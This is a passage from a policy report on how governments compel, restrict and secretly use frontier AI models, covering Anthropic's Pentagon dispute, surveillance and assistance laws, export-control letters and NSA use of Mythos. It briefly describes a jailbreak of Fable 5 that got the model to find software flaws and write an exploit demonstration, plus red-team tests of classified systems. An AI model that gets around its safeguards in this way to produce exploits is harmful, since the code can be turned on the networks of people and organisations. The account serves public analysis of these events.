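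Both courts can be right about the statutes because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts conflict on the First Amendment. Lin had the stronger evidence on motive, because Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown.

### The position in December 2026

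The FASCSA designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and ruled against the agencies that had cut off Anthropic on the president's order. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the FASCSA case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

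The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was close to finishing the move for classified work. Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government improved after it announced Mythos Preview. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model, and news reports at the time said the NSA, itself part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

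The threat of exclusion therefore failed as a way to obtain access. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and the Pentagon lost a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". The threat may still have worked on other developers, who saw what could happen to a lab that refused.

### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of force or refuse to fund it, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. A missile manufacturer does not choose the targets. If each AI supplier could set limits beyond the law, a commander would have to know every supplier's rules before planning an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight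 to the uncertainty this would create.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said during the talks in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but company executives would have had to approve or refuse a particular operation, perhaps within minutes.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that it knew how its models fail, that it wanted only two limits, and that any supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

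That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic sought a veto. Hegseth said in the February meeting that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A buyer with alternatives can get what it wants by changing supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The democratic argument justifies changing supplier, but not trying to cut the company off from every firm that also does business with the military, which Congress never authorised. The argument also relies on the word "lawful", and the executive often interprets surveillance law in secret, so voters can't judge the result.

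Anthropic's case is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer has technical knowledge about whether its model can safely select targets. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was partly that the law permits too much, and its engineers have no more standing on that question than other citizens. A company's right to refuse also becomes harder to defend as the number of alternative suppliers falls. If only three companies could supply a capability and all of them refused, they would in effect have made national policy.

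Congress could settle much of this by defining the permitted uses of AI in surveillance and weapons. Until it does, the fairest arrangement is probably that the developer states its limits before signing and the government buys elsewhere if it can't accept them. The contract should not include limits that require a phone call during an operation.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that allows the president, or a department acting for the president, to make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. Wilful refusal is a crime. A company can sue, and it can normally say publicly that it has received such an order.

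An order for hosted access to a model already on sale would fit the law fairly well, but a demand for an unrestricted version would be much more doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without the two prohibitions. If ordered to retrain the model, it could also have objected that the government was forcing it to create a new product and, arguably, to speak against its will. The same objections would apply to an order for the weights, which Anthropic does not sell.

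Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court ruled on these questions in the Anthropic case. President Biden had already used another part of the Act, its information-gathering powers, in a 2023 executive order that made AI developers report their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, developers voluntarily share models before release.

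Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview, and no government could have stopped a wide release. The Defense Production Act might have given the government a separate power to obtain the model for its own use, but the dispute with Anthropic did not test how far the Act reaches.

### Court-ordered help: Apple and the FBI

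In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but could not get past its passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection so that the FBI could try every passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, in this case a search warrant. Under a 1977 Supreme Court precedent, a court can require an outside company to help if it is closely enough connected to the matter, the burden is reasonable and the help is necessary.

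Apple refused in an open letter and asked the court to cancel the order. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software. It argued that Congress had never authorised such a demand, and that forcing engineers to write code violated the First Amendment. In a New York case, another magistrate rejected a similar request.

The day before the March hearing, the Justice Department said an outside party had shown the FBI another way in. The FBI bought the method, unlocked the phone and withdrew the case. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the method cost $900,000. The FBI said it could not submit the flaw to the government's equities review because it had not bought the technical details.

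The case left open whether a court can make a company weaken its own product. A developer ordered to remove a model's safeguards could repeat most of Apple's arguments and add that retraining the model would take more work than writing Apple's software would have. An order must support a particular case before a court, such as a warrant for one device, so a spy agency couldn't use it to get a model for general use against foreign networks. Courts often seal these orders, so it is hard to tell whether any AI developer has received one.

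### Surveillance directives in the United States

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's general rules each year but not the individual targets. A company that receives a directive must provide the information, facilities or assistance needed and keep the collection secret.

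In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies covered to include any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. The change followed a court ruling that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, fell outside the old definition. Critics warned that the new wording could cover almost any business with a server room. Congress extended the programme for only two years, so its scope can be debated at each renewal.

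A developer that hosts a model stores its customers' conversations, so it would probably fall within even the old definition. The government could use a directive to ask for a foreign user's exchanges with the model. These might be valuable to a spy agency, since a foreign security team that asks about its own code may reveal flaws it has not yet fixed. But a directive compels help with collecting communications, so using one to demand the weights or an unfiltered model would be a stretch.

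A company can challenge a directive in the special court, though it may have to do so in secret. Yahoo challenged an earlier version of the programme in 2007 and lost. The government had threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and the public learned of the threat only in 2014. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed Google and Microsoft among the companies supplying data. Both now develop AI models, and the secrecy rules would keep the public from learning whether a directive covered an AI product.

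### Britain's notices to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that it applied itself, where practicable. A senior judge must approve the notice. The operator can ask for a review or go to a tribunal, but it needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

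In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice requiring access to encrypted iCloud backups, reportedly including those of users outside Britain. The press disclosed the notice in February. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the notice in the tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October newspapers reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users.

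Apple could withdraw a feature from one country, and an AI developer could stop serving Britain. The Home Office would have less leverage over a developer whose staff, weights and most of its customers are in the United States. American diplomatic pressure probably did more than the tribunal to narrow the first notice to Apple.

The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough that a hosted AI service might count as one. Another provision, closer to what a hacking agency would want, lets the government require an operator to help carry out a warrant for breaking into equipment. No public case has tested whether that could oblige a developer to let its model write the exploit, and outsiders might not hear of an attempt because of the ban on disclosure.

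### Australia's 2018 Act

Australia's Assistance and Access Act covers a broad range of companies, including anyone who provides software or online services to people in the country. An agency can request voluntary help, the domestic security service or the police can order a company to give help it is already able to give, and the attorney-general can order a company to build the ability to help. The help can include providing technical information, removing a protection, or installing software.

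A company can ask for an independent assessment of an order to build something new, and can go to court. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine, which was about A$10 million when the law passed. Unauthorised disclosure can bring up to five years in prison. No order may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its product. A developer could argue that a version of its model without safeguards is such a weakness. The government could reply that a separate copy for one agency would leave other customers as safe as before.

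The Australian Signals Directorate, the agency that hacks foreign networks, can only make voluntary requests under the Act. Police reports for the Act's first two years listed voluntary requests but no compulsory orders, so companies may have preferred to cooperate rather than wait for an order. The reports do not name the companies.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. The law doesn't list what they may ask for, so its wording could cover access to a model, its weights, weaker safeguards or the work of a company's engineers.

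Scholars disagree about how much the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits these duties. People can complain about abuses, but the law provides no independent court review of a demand, and a company that publicly disclosed one could be punished for revealing secrets. Beijing has other ways to influence a developer. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

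The state would need this law to obtain models that a Chinese developer keeps to itself, or to get engineers to adapt a model to an agency's work. It does not need the law for a model such as GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. A demand under the law would leave no public trace, so the lack of a known case is poor evidence about how often such demands happen.

### Why exploit brokers need no compulsion

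A government seldom has to force an exploit broker to sell, because selling to governments is the broker's business. If one broker refuses, another may have an exploit for the same phone. The FBI's dispute with Apple over access to one phone ended when the agency found a seller with a suitable exploit and no longer needed Apple's help.

AI developers have proved replaceable for general military work too, since the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in only about seven months. The best model for hacking is harder to replace. For the first few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no other developer sold anything comparable, so a government that Anthropic refused would have been most tempted to use compulsion then.

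Legal compulsion is slow, however. Anthropic sued in March and the D.C. Circuit ruled in late September, more than six months later. By then, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a developer can delay an order for as long as the case lasts, open-weight models may be nearly as capable as the withheld model by the time the government gets it. An emergency order that takes effect immediately would avoid this delay, as the designation did when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it.

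A purchased exploit also works even if its author dislikes the buyer, but a copy of a model goes out of date within months, and the next version depends on researchers who can resign. During the Apple case, some of the company's engineers told reporters they might quit rather than write the software the FBI wanted. A government that seized a model's weights could use that model at once, but would still need the developer's cooperation to get the next one.

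## How a state decides who else gets the model

A government that has access to a withheld model can also try to keep it from others. This prolongs its intelligence agencies' head start, but it can also help defence, because each new user adds a way for the model to leak. In 2026 the US government first objected in private to new users of Mythos Preview, then ordered a voluntary review of new models, and ten days later used export law to bar foreigners from two of them.

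### The objection to 70 more organisations

By late April 2026, about 50 organisations, including the NSA, had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. White House officials told the company they opposed the expansion. The Wall Street Journal reported the objection on 29 April, and an unnamed administration official confirmed it that night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

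The officials reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own work with the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, as one of the doubters. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government. A longer list of users would also have carried some risk of leaks. Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

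The objection had no particular legal authority. Dean Ball summed up the government's position as "Just 'cause we said so" in his 4 May essay on AI policy, *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. Anthropic could have gone ahead, but it was already suing the Pentagon in two courts and had good reason to avoid a second dispute with the government.

About five weeks after the objection became public, Anthropic added some 150 organisations, about twice the 70 it had first proposed. Even a short delay can harm defenders. Mosk estimated that each of Glasswing's main partners disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than it otherwise would have. If each of the 70 organisations had disclosed a tenth as many extra flaws, a month's delay would have postponed the disclosure of about 250 flaws.

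### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In May the White House was drafting an order that asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks for up to 30 days.

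Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order sets no date for general release.

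The government's 30 days of access therefore come before the partners' access, and the partners include the companies that would write the patches. The government could have had Mythos Preview for a month before Microsoft or the Linux Foundation saw it. An agency could spend that month repairing its own networks or looking for ways to break into other people's. The order calls for requirements on how the government may use the model, which could limit agencies to testing, but it leaves the terms to be negotiated.

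A developer can decline to share a model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. The NSA also doesn't have to tell the developer the result, because the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate".

Clause 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The president gave up little by including it, since, as Just Security argued, he could not have imposed such a scheme without a statute. The clause limits only section 3, so the government keeps its other powers, including export controls.

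The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the case for a review window, which would give agencies time to look for ways a model could be abused before the public gets access to it. The service also warns that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if large developers stayed out, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

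The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the order gives the lead role to an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking tools, but other departments are only consulted under the order. They can vote against the NSA in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where it also has a large interest in the outcome.

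### What existed after the August deadline

On 3 August the White House said that the framework was complete and had met its deadline, but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went over it with industry the next day. Only a handful of companies attended, according to a source cited in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and smaller developers worried that the rules would favour models with a government seal of approval.

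Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. A month later, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cited another source who described the definition as the government telling developers that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The same article reported that companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

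The framework excludes open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Nobody can phase in access to weights that are already public. But the exclusion means that the review covers the models whose developers can still withdraw them, while an open model such as Kimi K3 reaches everyone at once.

The White House had not released the text of its AI testing framework by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

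De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable but objects to the procedure. The order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out, and developers can't appeal. By August, roughly 100 organisations had approved access under unpublished criteria. De Mooy proposes that a developer be free to release a model when the time expires unless the government names a law that lets it hold the model longer. She answers the argument for secrecy by noting that export rules have for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

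### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computers, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what followed. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic also complained of a 90-minute ultimatum, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington.

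Anthropic later tested the technique's results on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Katie Moussouris, who read the research paper at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. On the published evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they could not already get elsewhere.

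The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

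### How an "is-informed" letter works

Companies normally consult public rules to find out whether an export needs a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell a single company in a confidential letter that a particular kind of transaction now needs one. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would involve.

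The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give the second concern a factual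 basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement.

The larger legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. An engineer in Paris who asks Fable 5 to review some code receives only text, and the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

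Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule could plausibly cover a French employee who works directly with Anthropic's weights. It is much harder to apply to a customer who only sees the model's answers.

The government could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable for answers that would help an adversary attack a network. The government could also argue that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because users can ask it huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation.

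Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments weak. The letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. As for distillation, the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Export law therefore fits the weights well and might fit a finished exploit, but it is a poor fit for a ban on all questions from foreign users.

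According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Commerce could shut down two models worldwide on its own, even though a single secret flaw in Windows can go before a board of ten departments and agencies.

### Exemptions, restoration and the next model

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited Anthropic in the letter with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

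Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and the public version returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of computing power.

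Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal a week later removed most of the reason for a court to decide the question, so the government could use the same reading of the law again.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.6 on the day of the second letter. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what Commerce did to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to the request, but refusing would have looked risky two weeks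 after the government had cut off its main rival.

### Whether the state should control release

Ball's essay, which appeared a month before the order, compares what each group wants. Companies that maintain software want its flaws fixed, criminals want to exploit them, and contractors sell to both attackers and defenders. Governments sometimes keep a flaw for their own use, which in Ball's view makes them the only wholly legitimate actors with a reason to want the world's software less secure. If a state takes control of a model because it fears it, the model goes to a user that may prefer to leave flaws unfixed.

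Ball wants the United States to keep a strong hacking capability. Wide access to Mythos might help Microsoft find and fix flaws that American agencies had kept secret, but he would happily accept that loss in exchange for safer software. He expects that a regulator with sole power over releases would hoard models and expose developers to political pressure.

The premise is sound, since the United States would not need an equities review if its agencies always wanted flaws fixed. In a 5 June memorandum, Trump also told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government was thus seeking the models for its own use while setting up a process to decide who else could have them early.

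It is less clear that this incentive explains what officials did. In their April objection, they reportedly put the government's use ahead of use by 70 other organisations, but the reports don't show whether the government's use was offensive or defensive. The June order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, which an administration mainly concerned with protecting its stockpile would have little reason to do.

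Companies' incentives are also more mixed than Ball suggests. A software vendor wants its own flaws fixed, but the model's developer decides when to release the model and earns money by releasing it early. If attackers then use the model against a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. Amazon, whose report led to the June letter, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

Ball accepts some delay before the public gets a model of this kind, and says that Sacks, long a sceptic of AI regulation, does too. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further, writing that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing finds unacceptably dangerous. The state also has a defensive reason for delay. Tests with Mythos had exposed flaws in classified systems, and the agencies that run them need time to fix those flaws before more people can search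 for them.

The dispute is therefore mostly about who orders the delay and who can end it. Ball proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, check developers' safety claims. A civilian agency could also make the decision using tests and evidence from the NSA, which would keep the NSA's expertise while reducing its conflict of interest. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but Ball puts its budget at less than $10 million and says the White House had just fired CAISI's new director for having come from Anthropic. CAISI would need more money and a legal mandate before it could refuse a request from the NSA.

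### What allies lost

The letter of 12 June made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

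When Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would be back, it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing its international Glasswing partners with the government. Foreign defenders therefore waited longest for the version that can do the most security work. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether an allied government can become a "trusted partner" under the August framework.

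Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The possibility of losing the service was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and for Russia and China to invest in theirs. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

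Allies would find it harder to copy a leading AI model. The cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run AI. A government that wants a fallback sooner can download a Chinese open-weight model, which the American framework does not cover. It would keep that copy even if Beijing later stopped Chinese companies from publishing new models.

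## Secret use by intelligence agencies

The NSA was already using Mythos while other American officials were deciding who else could have it. The agency has had the model since at least April 2026, and nearly everything publicly known about its use there comes from anonymous officials talking to reporters. They say the agency has used it to test American networks, adapted it to its own needs, and tried it out with foreign targets in mind. No public evidence yet proves that the NSA has used the model to break into a foreign network.

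### From American networks to foreign ones

On 19 April, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. One source said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, but said most organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems. The NSA did not respond to questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

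Anthropic has confirmed part of this in court. The company said it had extended access to Mythos to "government partners" and often discussed with several agencies how best to use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as undisputed, but did not name the NSA in its account of the evidence.

In May the New York Times reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved a contract between Anthropic and the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarises the terms, which were then close to final. The contract barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over. The NSA needed Anthropic partly because intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others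 on their classified networks, while Mythos could run on older chips. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to Congress's agreement, so the NSA may not depend on Anthropic for long.

In June, the Financial Times cited people familiar with the arrangement in reporting that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the engineers were helping to adapt the model for "specialized applications". The sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

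Other outlets interpreted the same report differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes operations against China and Iran as already under way. In *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, Curry (2026) writes that the agency started with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had only begun to explore offensive use. Curry's version fits the evidence better, since the Financial Times' sources described what the model could do in Chinese or Iranian networks, but no actual break-in. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared on 6 June.

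The fullest account came in August, in a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Current and former officials said the agency was running critical tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. It had the model on an "experimental" basis and was using it to test the American military's defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

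"Experimental" could mean that the NSA was preparing for an operation, for example by running Mythos against a copy of a foreign ministry's network built from the same commercial software. It could also mean that the agency was probing the ministry's own machines, which would already be an operation even if it took no files. The August account leaves open which of these the NSA was doing.

### The test on classified systems

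In the best-known claim about the NSA and Mythos, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder version, reported in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing and that it had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The Economist's defence editor wrote that an American official thought Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which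 authorised testers attack a network so that its owner can fix the flaws they find.

The milder version is more plausible. Agencies usually keep classified networks apart from the internet, so a tester normally starts with access that an outsider would lack. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, adds that nobody has claimed an attacker compromised a real system, though the Associated Press account relies on a single official, who had a reason to play down weaknesses in the systems that hold American secrets.

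Later accounts added to the story. Chomsky writes in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* that Mythos 5 entered almost all of the NSA's systems. The tests more likely used an older model, Mythos Preview, which the agencies had had since April. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke.

### How the NSA lost part of its access

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, also affected the NSA. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites one person familiar with the matter who said that some analysts had learned they would lose the model, and another who said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. According to the official quoted by The Economist's editor, the NSA's red teams lost access because their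 authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing.

This mixed result suggests that the NSA had at least two kinds of access. Anthropic can cut off a model that runs on its own or a cloud company's servers, but not the models it has delivered to the Pentagon's classified systems. Analysts who lost Mythos 5 were therefore probably using a hosted version, and an older version that remained available may have been running on the government's machines. The reported plan to run Mythos on the NSA's existing chips supports this explanation.

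Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) and Engadget both reported the decision, but neither listed the NSA among those organisations. The agency had versions of Mythos in August, so it had either kept them throughout or lost them only briefly.

### What the developer can see and limit

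*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret work. Clearance lets its staff enter secure facilities, but doesn't let the company see what customers do there.

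Anthropic cannot monitor Claude Gov or switch it off once the Pentagon is running it. This is the best evidence of how much Anthropic can see of government use of its models, but the company has not published the equivalent terms for Mythos at the NSA.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that, under its Pentagon agreement, the company runs its models only in the cloud, operates and updates its own filters, and keeps cleared staff involved. It says that rivals, by contrast, removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The agreement does not cover the NSA, which would have to negotiate a new one.

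| | Anthropic's public service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see requests? | Yes, and it keeps Fable traffic for 30 days | No | Its filters process them, and cleared staff are involved |
| Can it block a request? | Yes | Only through the model's training | Yes |
| Can it switch the model off? | Yes | No | Probably, since the model runs only in the cloud |
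| How can it enforce its terms? | Filters and closing accounts | Contract alone | Filters and ending the contract |

OpenAI's arrangement gives a developer more control, but filters can more easily catch a request to track a named American, which is suspicious in itself, than a request to find flaws in a common firewall. The firewall request looks the same whether the analyst wants to protect a hospital or enter a foreign ministry. To tell these apart, even a developer with complete logs would have to know what the agency did next, which the agency would keep secret.

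A model's training still limits what it will do when its developer can't see how it is being used. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to give the agency a suitable version. An intelligence agency can also complain about refusals, and it will know about them long before anyone outside the agency does.

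The Anthropic engineers inside the NSA may see more than the company's logs could record. They would learn what analysts ask of the model and which applications the agency wants. But secrecy law would stop them from telling colleagues who lack the clearance or have no need to know, which could include most of the people who write Anthropic's usage policies. The company can withdraw its engineers if it learns that something is wrong, but they may be unable to tell it about the problem.

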